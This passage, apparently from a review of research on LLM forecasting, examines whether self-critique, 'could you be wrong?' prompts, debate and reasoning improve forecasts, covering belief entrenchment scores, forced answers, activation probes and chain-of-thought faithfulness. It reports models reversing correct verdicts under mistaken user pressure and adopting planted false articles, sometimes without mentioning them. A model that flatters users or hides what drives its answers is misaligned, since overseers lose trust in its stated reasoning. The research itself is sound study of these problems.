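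### Reviewing past forecasts and trying again

A forecaster can also criticise its track record instead of a single forecast. In a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve on Forecasting*, Kacholia (2025) tested this on nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had recent news articles, and Kacholia averaged five forecasts for each question.

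The models forecast 87 resolved Metaculus questions in batches of five or ten. After each batch, each model was given its forecasts and reasoning, what had happened and why, and its Brier score. It then analysed its mistakes in writing and revised its forecasting prompt to address them. Kacholia compared the first and last versions of the prompt on 49 questions not used in this process. The first version was a good prompt from earlier research, so the models could not improve merely by fixing a careless one.

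No model's Brier score improved significantly between the first and last prompts. Scores got worse in 13 of the 17 comparisons, though only GPT-4o-mini's worsened significantly, by 0.061 with batches of five and 0.041 with batches of ten. The models had plenty of room to improve, since seven of the nine scored worse overall than they would have by always answering 50%.

GPT-4o-mini's average forecast rose from 58% to 67% with batches of five, while 53% of the test events happened. Kacholia attributes the worse score to this rise. But raising every forecast by nine points would have worsened the score by only about 0.017. The rest must have come from changes that varied between questions and tended to move forecasts away from the actual outcomes.

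A single outcome is a poor guide to whether a forecast was wrong, so outcomes are less dependable than the feedback that helps models correct themselves on other tasks. Reading why a surprising event happened can make a reasonable forecast look like a mistake, and one surprise among five questions is enough for a model to write a page of lessons. The models kept finding things to add, and the prompts grew by about 8% with every revision.

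The reviewed text could also be a poor guide to the forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best average score of the nine. But when asked whether Yoon Suk Yeol would still be president of South Korea at the end of 2024, it began sensibly and then, partway through 32,000 tokens of reasoning, started writing an imaginary conversation about Paris.

Kacholia's thesis is good evidence that its models couldn't use known outcomes to improve their forecasting method. It is only indirect evidence about whether they could improve a forecast by arguing against it before the outcome was known, because they were never asked to do that.

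### Asking "Could you be wrong?"

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, is more hopeful. He offers a version of the retrieval account, arguing that a model was trained on a great deal of contrary evidence but tends to give a short, confident and conventional first answer. Asking "could you be wrong?" afterwards should bring out what that answer left out. He demonstrates this with three conversations with ChatGPT-4o from July 2025.

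In one example, ChatGPT had to assign words such as "home" and "salary" to either Sara or John. It gave all the family words to Sara and all the work words to John. When asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional stereotypes. In another, it answered a medical question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented to see whether models would admit ignorance. When asked whether it could be wrong, it pointed out that the disorder appeared to be fictional. In a third, it described the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less often or are less satisfied when they are offered more options. When asked the same question, it mentioned failed replications and critical reviews that it had left out of its first answer.

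The failed replications in the third conversation are clearly a counterconsideration. They are specific, they count against the original answer, and the model must already have had this information when it gave that answer. The first conversation is much weaker evidence because the original instructions ruled out any additional text, so ChatGPT could not have mentioned stereotypes in its first answer even if it otherwise would have.

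Hills got similar results when he ran each conversation more than ten times, and comparable ones with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, so his examples are unlikely to be flukes. But in all three cases he knew beforehand that something was wrong with the usual answer, and he did not ask the question after correct answers. All the replies he prints begin by agreeing that the model could be wrong. If the model would also say this after correctly giving the boiling point of water, the admission does not help to identify wrong answers.

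Hills also didn't test a neutral follow-up for comparison, such as "Is there anything to add?", which might have prompted the model to mention the failed replications just as well. The conversations contain no probabilities or measure of accuracy, so they can't show whether the new material would change a forecast by the right amount. Hills cites Herzog and Hertwig's four-step method as improving people's judgements about ten times as much as a plain second guess, but White and Antonakis's reanalysis found no such advantage.

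A fair version of this experiment for forecasting would take several hundred questions that later resolve, record the model's probability for each, ask it either "could you be wrong?" or a neutral question, and then record a second probability. Asking "could you be wrong?" would be useful if it lowered the forecasts that were too high without changing the others.

### Giving way and holding on

Recent models may sometimes concede too easily. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), five models reviewed code changes, and a user then criticised their verdicts. Mistaken criticism made the models reverse correct verdicts 9% to 28% of the time on one set of changes, with the newest model at the low end, and 7% to 15% of the time on another set.

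The paper's remedy has the model record its claims and its confidence in them on a checklist, and follow a rule for revising them. False reversals then fell to nearly zero, but a rule forbidding all changes would have done the same, so this figure alone doesn't show better judgement. The method also improved the newest model's confidence estimates on Humanity's Last Exam, lowering their Brier score from 0.438 to 0.344. Asking "Could you be wrong?" challenges a model more gently than a user's mistaken complaint does, and nobody knows how much it triggers the same compliance.

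Without outside pressure, models seem to be too confident in what they have written. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same multiple-choice answers when presented as the model's own and as the user's. The models were consistently more confident in answers presented as their own. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's.

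If forecasts work the same way, a model asked to review "your forecast of 80%" would start with a bias towards that forecast that it would not have towards a stranger's 80%. Researchers could easily test this by attributing the same forecast and reasoning to someone else. The two tendencies also make it hard to interpret whether a model changes its forecast. It may keep a forecast because it is its own or abandon it because someone questioned it, regardless of how good the objection is.

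### First and last forecasts in 2026

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked how forecasts developed in two versions of a research agent, DeepForecaster, trained with different reinforcement learning methods. The agents stopped at intervals to record their beliefs and the probability they gave the event.

| Version and test | First Brier score | Last Brier score |
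|---|---|---|
| PPO, 229 ForecastBench questions | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| PPO, 53 FutureX questions | 0.153 | 0.133 |
| PPO, 126 simulated Polymarket questions | 0.177 | 0.147 |
| GRPO, 229 ForecastBench questions | 0.176 | 0.183 |

The PPO version improved by 0.020 to 0.040, compared with 0.014 for the best prompt in Schoenegger and colleagues' main analysis. But the agents gathered information between the first record and the last, so the gains cannot be attributed to self-criticism. The GRPO version could also do research, and its average confidence on ForecastBench rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its accuracy fell slightly.

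One of the paper's examples does look like a forecaster catching its own mistake. The agent reread the question's timing requirements and lowered its forecast to 58%, then 47%, then 45%, and the event did not happen. In another example, it replaced a generic assumption with information about the particular event and raised its forecast to 95%, and the event happened. Both revisions had a specific reason. A model can also check a deadline against the question's wording without any new facts, so a well-aimed review could have caught the timing error before the research began.

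## Whether a model's first leaning predicts its revision

The prompting experiments mostly compared final forecasts, so they could not show whether a model revised its forecast because of an objection or out of habit. The direction of a model's revisions over many questions can help to distinguish the two, and researchers can measure that direction before anyone knows the outcomes.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a court will rule by 30 June, and is about to look up the hearing date. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the hearing comes before the deadline, which would raise her forecast to 95%, and a 25% chance that it comes after, which would lower it to 35%. Her average forecast after looking it up would be 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%, the same as her current forecast. If a late hearing would lower her forecast only to 55%, the average would be 85%, so she should already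 be forecasting 85%.

A rational forecaster's expected next forecast equals her current one. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. It holds because her current probability for an event is the average of the probabilities she would give it after seeing each possible piece of new evidence, weighted by how likely she is to see that evidence.

The property still allows the forecaster to think her forecast will probably rise. A rise is three times as likely as a fall, but the possible fall is three times as large, so the average change is zero. She can also expect to become more confident. Her forecast will be either 95% or 35%, so the probability she gives to the likelier outcome will average 87.5%, up from 80%. The agents in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* became more confident as they did research, which alone is no sign of bias.

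Self-critique usually adds no new facts. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from it, because she would already have drawn every conclusion from what she knew. Real forecasters notice things by thinking longer, and the same rule applies to what they notice.

### Turning the property into a score

*Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* had already used the martingale property to test how models learn from examples in a prompt. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied it to written reasoning. For each step of reasoning, they took the probability before the step, b, and the change that followed, Δb. They then fitted a straight line through all the pairs:

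Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error.

The slope β₁, called the Martingale Score, equals the covariance of Δb and b divided by the variance of b. For a rational forecaster, the average change is zero whatever the starting probability, so the covariance and the slope are zero. A positive slope means high forecasts tend to rise compared with low ones. He et al. call this belief entrenchment, a tendency to revise in the direction one already leaned.

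DeepSeek V3, for example, had a slope of 0.0335 per reasoning step on forecasting questions. A prior of 0.8 therefore predicts a change about one percentage point higher than a prior of 0.5 does (0.0335 × 0.3 ≈ 0.01). The effect could build up over a long chain of thought. If the slope stayed the same for ten steps, the gap between the two forecasts would grow from 30 percentage points to about 42 (30 × 1.0335¹⁰ ≈ 42).

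The score can miss other predictable revisions because it ignores β₀. A model that lowered every forecast by five points would score zero, although its revisions would be completely predictable. When the slope is positive, high forecasts may have risen, or they may have fallen by less than low ones. He and colleagues' main results don't distinguish these cases because they give slopes without β₀.

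### Six models and three kinds of question

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and resolved after the models' training data ended. Other questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite arguments against their opinions, and from OpenReview. For the OpenReview questions, the models had to decide whether a conference should accept a research paper.

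The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves that took the opposing side. They had no system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the question), one that encouraged critical thinking, or one that told them to conform to their prior belief. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, then read the text and gave a probability after each step.

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. These are the averages over the six models:

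| Questions | No prompt | Critical thinking | Conform to prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

All 18 forecasting slopes were positive, and 15 were statistically significant. They were smaller than the slopes for opinions, perhaps because forecasting questions give a model more facts to work with.

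The three negative slopes all came from paper review with the instruction to conform. This is odd, because that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment. Some models may have argued for the same verdict on almost every paper. The predictions that started far from that verdict would then have moved furthest towards it, giving a negative slope even though the reasoning was completely one-sided.

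*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers an account of why reasoning might follow a first guess. In its idealised model, the guess comes first and each later word depends on it, so words that fit the guess are more likely than words that contradict it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a work of economic theory, describes how someone who doesn't fully trust a source may treat an unwelcome finding as a reason to trust the source less, and so discount the finding. A model could similarly dismiss an objection because it conflicts with the forecast. Neither account has been shown to explain He and colleagues' slopes.

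### Telling the model that it may be wrong

The critical-thinking prompt is close to a plain request for self-critique. It tells the model to "Always consider the possibility that you may be wrong" and to be very cautious about reinforcing its existing beliefs. The opposite prompt tells it to "Exclusively emphasize arguments in favor of your existing belief". These are the forecasting slopes with chain of thought:

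| Model | No prompt | Critical thinking | Conform to prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.074 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.052 |

The critical-thinking prompt lowered the slope for three models and raised it for the other three. Its average benefit comes almost entirely from Gemini. Without Gemini, the average slope is 0.022 with no prompt and 0.021 with the critical-thinking prompt.

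Gemini's result is also the hardest to trust. Gemini was the only model with a higher slope with no prompt than with the instruction to conform, which suggests 0.076 may be unusually high by chance. He and colleagues also ran Gemini with much more randomness in its choice of words than the other models.

In a regression that combined all the experiments, He and colleagues found no significant difference between the critical-thinking prompt and no prompt. They suggest that training has already given models most of what such a prompt could add. But the models' slopes were positive without a prompt, so there was still entrenchment to remove, which makes this explanation less convincing. A general reminder that it could be wrong may not help a model find a particular objection.

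The instruction to conform raised the slope for five of the six models, so the score is sensitive to one-sided reasoning. But a lower slope would not prove that a model had found better objections. DeepSeek V3 could reduce its slope from 0.0335 to zero by moving every new forecast about 3% of the way back towards 50%, regardless of the question. A prompt that warns a model against reinforcing its beliefs might cause it to do this.

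More specific instructions have worked better on another task. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models three numbers that fit a hidden rule and had them look for the rule by testing other triples. In the classic version for people, the numbers are 2, 4 and 6 and the rule is any increasing sequence. Someone who guesses "rising by two" and tests 8, 10 and 12 learns little, because those numbers fit both the guess and the real rule. Testing 1, 2 and 9 would expose the mistake, because they fit only the real rule.

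Prompts adapted from research on people raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. With one prompt, the model had to pick a property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. Like asking people to consider the opposite, this gives the model something specific to look for. But the models also got immediate feedback on whether each triple fitted the rule, whereas a forecaster who thinks of an objection gets no such feedback.

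### Arguing with a copy

With debate, none of the 18 forecasting slopes was statistically significant. They ranged from −0.093 to 0.056 and averaged about −0.01. He and colleagues conclude from their combined regression that debate reduces entrenchment.

The forecasting results on their own are weaker evidence against entrenchment than their lack of statistical significance suggests. DeepSeek R1's slope of 0.012 with chain of thought was significant, but its larger slope of 0.056 under debate was not. The debate estimates were therefore much less precise, and could have missed entrenchment as large as the chain-of-thought experiments found.

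Debate can also lower the slope without improving anyone's judgement. If the speaker for yes raises the judge's probability to 70% and the speaker for no then lowers it to 60%, the drop follows a high number because of the speaking order. This lowers the slope even if both speakers repeat themselves.

Debate did not help everywhere, either. In paper review, the average slope was 0.14 with debate and 0.06 with chain of thought, although a debate turn may contain more reasoning than a chain-of-thought step. Each copy of the model also had to defend an assigned side, so these debates differ from having copies review each other's independent forecasts.

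### Whose beliefs the score measures

The probabilities came from a judge, GPT-4o, rather than from the models being tested. He and colleagues instructed the judge to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including one before the first step. The slope therefore describes how GPT-4o's estimates changed as it read the reasoning, which may differ from how the tested model's own forecast would have changed.

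The judge also received the entire chain of thought at once and filled in all the probabilities in one reply. It had instructions to consider only the steps up to each point, but it could see how the reasoning ended. Suppose a model's forecasts on two questions both actually start at 50%, and one rises to 70% while the other falls to 30%. If seeing the endings leads the judge to estimate the starting points as 52% and 48% respectively, the forecast with the higher estimated start will be the one that rises, and the slope will be positive even without any entrenchment.

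He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's probabilities against those of other judges. The correlations were 0.75 to 0.78 with three other models, and 0.88 and 0.72 with two people, who rated about 20 problems each. The numbers are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to GPT-4o. But the agreement doesn't rule out the problem with seeing the ending, which could affect every judge of the text in the same way.

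Random error works in the opposite direction. If a judge reads a steady 70% belief as 75% at one step and correctly at the next, the forecast seems to fall from a high starting point. If it first reads 65%, the forecast seems to rise from a low one. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, showed that a perfectly rational forecaster would then have an expected slope of

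−σ²/(V + σ²),

where V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. In their simulation, a rational agent scored −0.035. They corrected this by using the belief one step earlier to predict the change, since its measurement error is unrelated to the errors in the two later readings. The corrected score was 0.002. Claude Opus 4.8 had spotted the bias while checking their work for bugs, though its proposed fix was incomplete.

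The error of −0.035 is about as large as He and colleagues' average forecasting slope of 0.037, so the true entrenchment could be much stronger than they reported. How much stronger depends on whether the judge's errors change from step to step, because an error that stays the same throughout a question doesn't affect the measured change. A judge that assigns all its numbers in one reply probably makes many such constant errors, so the bias would be small.

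### Too timid at first or too bold at the end

A positive slope shows that the earlier and later forecasts are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose a model starts at 60% on questions where the event happens 75% of the time, and at 40% on questions where it happens 25% of the time. If its reasoning moves the forecasts to 75% and 25%, its slope will be strongly positive and its expected Brier score will improve from 0.21 to 0.19. The score improves because the first forecasts were too close to 50%, and the revision corrected this by moving them further in the direction they already leaned.

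He and colleagues found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the actual outcome on average, except under the instruction to conform. This may not mean that the first answers were too timid, because the study measured the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. For an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% is on average 0.48 away from the outcome, while a forecast of 100% is only 0.40 away. The expected Brier score rightly gets worse, from 0.24 to 0.40.

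Comparing revisions with the errors that remain afterwards would be a better test. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) does this for a model that predicts the next values in a series of numbers. The model overreacted to new values. Its revised predictions tended to be too high when it had raised them and too low when it had lowered them. If entrenched forecasts have the same pattern, the reasoning went too far. If the revisions don't predict the remaining errors, the first answers probably didn't go far enough. He and colleagues had the outcomes of their forecasting questions but did not report this comparison.

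### The link with accuracy

He and colleagues report that experiments with steeper slopes had worse Brier scores. For forecasting with chain of thought, a slope of zero corresponded to a score slightly below 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to a score above 0.25, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

Each point in this comparison is a whole experiment, such as GPT-4o reasoning with the critical-thinking prompt. The relationship remained when He and colleagues adjusted for differences between models, prompts, reasoning methods and subjects. They describe it as causal, but these adjustments can't rule out other explanations, such as a particular combination of model and prompt producing both poorer reasoning and more extreme forecasts.

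The low accuracy of these forecasts suggests a simple explanation: entrenchment moves them away from 50%, which tends to worsen the Brier score when forecasts contain almost no information about the outcomes. The same movement could improve the score if the forecasts were more informative and initially too close to 50%. The comparison also used the absolute value of the slope, so it treated moving too far towards the first answer and moving too far away from it as the same fault.

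*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested whether models reached the same probability when the same pieces of evidence came in a different order, and whether the combined effect of two opposing pieces matched what their separate effects implied. Good forecasts overall did not guarantee consistency on these tests, so checking accuracy and checking the direction of revisions can't replace each other.

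### Reasoning models and new evidence

DeepSeek R1 was the only model in the main experiments trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length. With chain of thought, its forecasting slope averaged 0.026 across the three prompts, the lowest of any model, and it showed significantly less entrenchment than the others overall. He et al. acknowledge that they did not study such models systematically.

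Later results on reasoning models conflict, even for the same model. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on Qwen3-32B's extended reasoning, it discovered 41% of the hidden rules instead of 33%, but its ratio of tests that contradicted its current guess to tests that agreed with it fell from 0.50 to 0.14. In *DERELAB* (2026), which uses logic puzzles where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, extended reasoning suppressed the same model's confirmation bias. The tasks may explain the difference, because the first, which is closer to self-critique, requires a model to look for contrary evidence, while the second supplies it.

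Models can also move too far when they receive new data. Akke and colleagues had five newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments and see the results. The models showed no entrenchment. Even after the correction for random error, their slopes were negative, and their beliefs moved more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. The models in the study by He and colleagues received no new results while they reasoned about forecasts, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together, though, they make it unlikely that entrenchment is a fixed trait of language models.

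Forecasts may drift even when a model makes no argument. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. They calculated its probabilities directly, without a judge. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with answers from separate runs greatly reduced the drift. Researchers who ask for a forecast, a critique and a second forecast could mistake this kind of drift for an effect of the critique, unless they include a control group that answers twice without a critique.

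How much a forecast should change also depends on how much evidence it was based on, which readers can't tell from the probability alone. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives the example of a coin that has landed heads once in two tosses and another that has landed heads 20 times in 40. If every bias was equally likely before the tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. One more head should raise the first forecast to 60% and the second only to about 51%. A model that barely changes its forecast after a fair objection may be giving the objection too little weight, or it may have based its first answer on evidence as strong as the 40 tosses.

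## How much of a forecast is fixed before the reasoning begins

He and colleagues traced a model's changing belief by having a judge read its reasoning. A more direct test is to prevent the model from reasoning and see whether it gives the same forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using a forecasting model from the company Eternis. The researchers work at Eternis and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

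Eternis's forecasters have 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for 2026. Sarfati and colleagues tested the larger one without its reasoning, and used the smaller one to study how the reasoning relates to the evidence. The questions, such as which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence, call for a short answer. Most prompts include about five news articles. The model gives an answer and the probability that it is right.

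### Forcing an answer

A forced answer is the answer a model gives when an experimenter makes it skip its reasoning. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model the usual question, background and articles.
2. Write the start of its reply for it, consisting of an empty reasoning section and the marker that opens the final answer.
3. Let the model continue from there, so that the next thing it writes is its answer.
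4. Compare this answer and its stated confidence with those from runs where the model reasoned freely.

Asking for an immediate answer is less reliable than forcing one, because many models reason anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked Qwen4-Max for only the final answer to competition mathematics problems, with its reasoning mode off. It wrote a long answer 79% of the time. Chain of thought seemed to improve its accuracy by only 2.7 points compared with these requested answers, but it improved accuracy by 16.0 points compared with forced answers. Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models, which makes those models harder to test without it.

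Sarfati and colleagues ran the 32B model ten times on each question with reasoning and ten times without it.

| Questions | Forced answer matched the usual answer | Correlation of confidence with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 (no articles in the prompt) | 56% | 0.78 |

On the main test set, reasoning changed the most common answer for about a third of the questions. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs. In the 8B model, the share of runs that gave a question's most common answer fell from 66% to 30% as the researchers made its word choices more random. Comparing two separate batches of runs with reasoning would show how often the most common answer changes by chance.

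Average confidence on each question was almost the same with and without reasoning, but this is confidence in whichever answer the model gave, and reasoning can change the answer. Suppose a model forecasts without reasoning that a trial will open in London, with 60% confidence, and after reasoning says Manchester, also with 60% confidence. Its stated confidence is unchanged, but its probability for London has fallen from 60% to at most 40%. The correlation of 0.90 is therefore weaker evidence of a fixed forecast than it would be for yes-or-no questions.

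### What the reasoning added

Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main test set, and by less on the other two. About two thirds of the 302 forced answers were wrong. Reasoning corrected 4% of these, only about eight questions, and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. In the rest, it presumably led to a different wrong answer.

This resembles the finding that reflection in mathematics mostly confirms the first answer, but the reason may be different. When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the candidates to which the model gave much probability. The 8B model was right 86% to 94% of the time when an article in its prompt contained the answer, and 26% to 33% of the time otherwise. The model probably lacked the decisive fact in many of the cases it got wrong, so the low rate of correction is poor evidence that it keeps wrong answers even when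 it has the information to correct them.

Sarfati and colleagues also measured how widely the model spread its probability over different answers before reasoning. They took its eight most likely answers, scaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is 0 if one answer has all the probability and ln 8 ≈ 2.08 if all eight are equally likely. The questions were then divided into thirds.

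| Spread of candidate answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 54% | 56% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% |
| Highest third | 9% | 13% |

They conclude that reasoning is worth the extra tokens mainly in the middle third, and that questions in the highest third need more evidence instead. But reasoning added four points in both thirds, and with about 100 questions in each, even the difference between two points and four may be chance. The practical result is firmer. A simple program that used the spread and similar signals to decide when the model should answer immediately saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

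Reasoning also concentrated the model's probability on its leading candidate for about two thirds of the questions. This could happen without the model becoming more confident in its forecast. Once a chain of thought has concluded that the trial will open in London, "London" is almost certain to be the next word of the answer, even if the model still puts the chance that London is right at only 60%.

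### Reading confidence from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each word. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one of the simplest kinds, for yes-or-no answers. The paper records the activations just before the reasoning begins, averages them separately for questions the model goes on to answer yes and no, and subtracts the no average from the yes average. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe predicts yes when the activations on a new question point that way. If it predicts well on questions it was not trained on, the activations contained information about the eventual answer before the reasoning began.

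Sarfati and colleagues instead trained their probes to predict whether the model's answer would be right. Their main probe combines the activations from one layer of the 8B model across the whole text, calculates a weighted sum z, and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the forecaster unchanged.

The probe's probabilities were off by 4.4 points on average, compared with 9.3 points for the model's stated confidence. When the model said 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. But the two were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence). The probe had learned from thousands of marked answers how often the model is right, and a formula fitted to the same answers could probably have corrected the stated confidence too. So the probe's better calibration is weak evidence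 that this model knew more than it expressed. The evidence is stronger for another model, GLM-4.5-Air, where a probe also ranked the answers better than stated confidence did (AUC of 0.783 against 0.691).

Probes that read only the prompt ranked the 8B model's answers about as well as the probe that also read its reasoning. But the prompt-only probes could have done so by learning to recognise hard questions, or prompts with no useful article, without any information about which answer the model would give.

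### Removing an article and planting a false one

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. To test this, Sarfati and colleagues changed the evidence and checked whether the forecast and the reasoning changed together. In the first experiment, they removed one real article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. They ran each version three times and compared the average stated probability with the average for the full prompt.

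Removing an article moved the probability by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. Overall, the size of the forecast change correlated at only 0.22 with the amount of change in the text.

These figures probably overstate how often an article had a hidden influence. An average of three runs is imprecise. If the stated probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, chance alone would produce 460 shifts of more than 5 points, which the text would not be expected to reflect. The measure of textual change is also crude, because it combines word overlap with the similarity of character sequences. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" would barely affect it, while a complete paraphrase of the same argument would look like a major change.

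In the second experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write a misleading article for each of 489 questions, then added each article to the forecaster's prompt for that question. Another run of Claude judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned the article.

| Response to the false article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Adopted it and cited it | 81.2% |
| Mentioned it but resisted it | 14.7% |
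| Adopted it without mentioning it | 2.5% |

The results of the two experiments are compatible, even though the forecaster seems to hide what influenced its forecast in the first and disclose it in the second. Suppose five articles about the disputed merger all suggest a quick ruling, and removing one lowers the forecast from 80% to 73%. The model can make the same case from the other four, and it can't mention an article it never saw. A false report that the hearing has moved to 8 July, by contrast, contradicts the other articles and changes the forecast a great deal, so a model that relies on it will naturally mention it.

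The experiments also used different standards. A model can cite all five articles, which would count as openness in the second experiment, without revealing that one of them accounts for seven points of its forecast. Its reasoning may show which evidence it used without reliably showing how much each piece mattered. If so, a critic that relies on that text could focus on a reason that hardly affects the forecast.

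The second experiment also shows that the model seldom discounted the false article. The model had no means of checking it, and relying on the articles in its prompt is normally sensible, but the article's conflict with the others was a reason for some doubt.

Across both experiments, a probe for correctness moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the figure was 79%. Sarfati and colleagues therefore call the probe a lie detector, which goes too far because a model can leave out an influence without concealing it. If the probe was applied to the same runs that produced the probabilities, it would also pick up chance differences in confidence between them. Still, agreement this frequent suggests that the activations contain information about how a forecast moves that is missed by comparing the texts.

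### Larger models and harder questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied forced answers and probes to two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and gpt-oss-120b. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions rather than making forecasts. On a general-knowledge test, both methods could often identify the final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before another language model could identify it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the methods' accuracy began close to chance and improved as the reasoning went on, particularly for DeepSeek-R1.

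Reasoning helps more when a question requires several steps than when the model can recall the answer. Forecasting questions may fit neither description, because the decisive fact is often missing. This could explain why reasoning added only 1.9 points for Eternis's model, compared with 16.0 points for Qwen4-Max in mathematics.

Boppana and colleagues also checked whether expressions of doubt were genuine. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to the general-knowledge test, the probe's confidence in one answer was at least 90% throughout. Changes of mind, such as reconsidering or backtracking, appeared in 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% of the steps in the others. Written doubt is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but the claim in the paper's summary that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where beliefs shift is stronger than these figures support. The doubt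 tended to follow a shift in the probe's reading in some tests and precede it in others, and the remaining tests showed no clear pattern.

A probe may reveal only which word the model is about to write, rather than what it believes, according to Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle, their probes identified that candidate 97% of the time and the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. The pattern was reversed in a different test of Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, so the problem is not universal. Forced answers avoid it because they record an answer the model actually gives.

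Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced Qwen3-4B, a small model, to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Not counting very brief switches, the model changed its answer in only 32% of cases, and it wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. But the average includes tasks where the model chose a software tool, and its answer almost never changed on those. Nobody can identify the last change until the reasoning has finished, so the text after it may have been a check that found nothing wrong.

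Causal evidence also suggests that an early decision can shape the reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that probes could predict whether a model would use a tool, sometimes before it began to reason. They then altered the model's activations to push it towards the opposite decision. This reversed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning. A model that can justify an imposed decision could presumably also justify a forecast it arrived at for poor reasons.

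### When reasoning changes the probability

Other forecasting experiments suggest that reasoning matters more for some models. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 forecast events from January to March 2026 at five levels of reasoning effort. They used a version of the Brier score that gives 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for making no forecast. With no reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored far below 0, although the accuracy of its top answers suffered less. Its score and accuracy both improved with more effort, up to the second-highest level. Goel and colleagues could read some models' reasoning, and they saw those models use many tokens to decide what probability to give.

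Two differences may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that confidence doesn't depend on reasoning. Eternis had trained its models on thousands of questions in the same format, so they may have learned to state a reasonable confidence immediately. GPT-5.5 searched for news itself and used its tools much more at high effort, so it may have improved because it had better information.

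Results from tasks closer to a single judgement are mixed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reasoning raised Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 points, and GPT-5 gained less with each increase in reasoning effort. The accuracy of Llama 3.1, which had no special training in reasoning, fell from 30% to 27% when it was asked to reason first. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked nine models for probability estimates. The amount of reasoning had a significant effect on only four of them, and it mattered less than the choice of model.

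### Reasoning without an instruction to object

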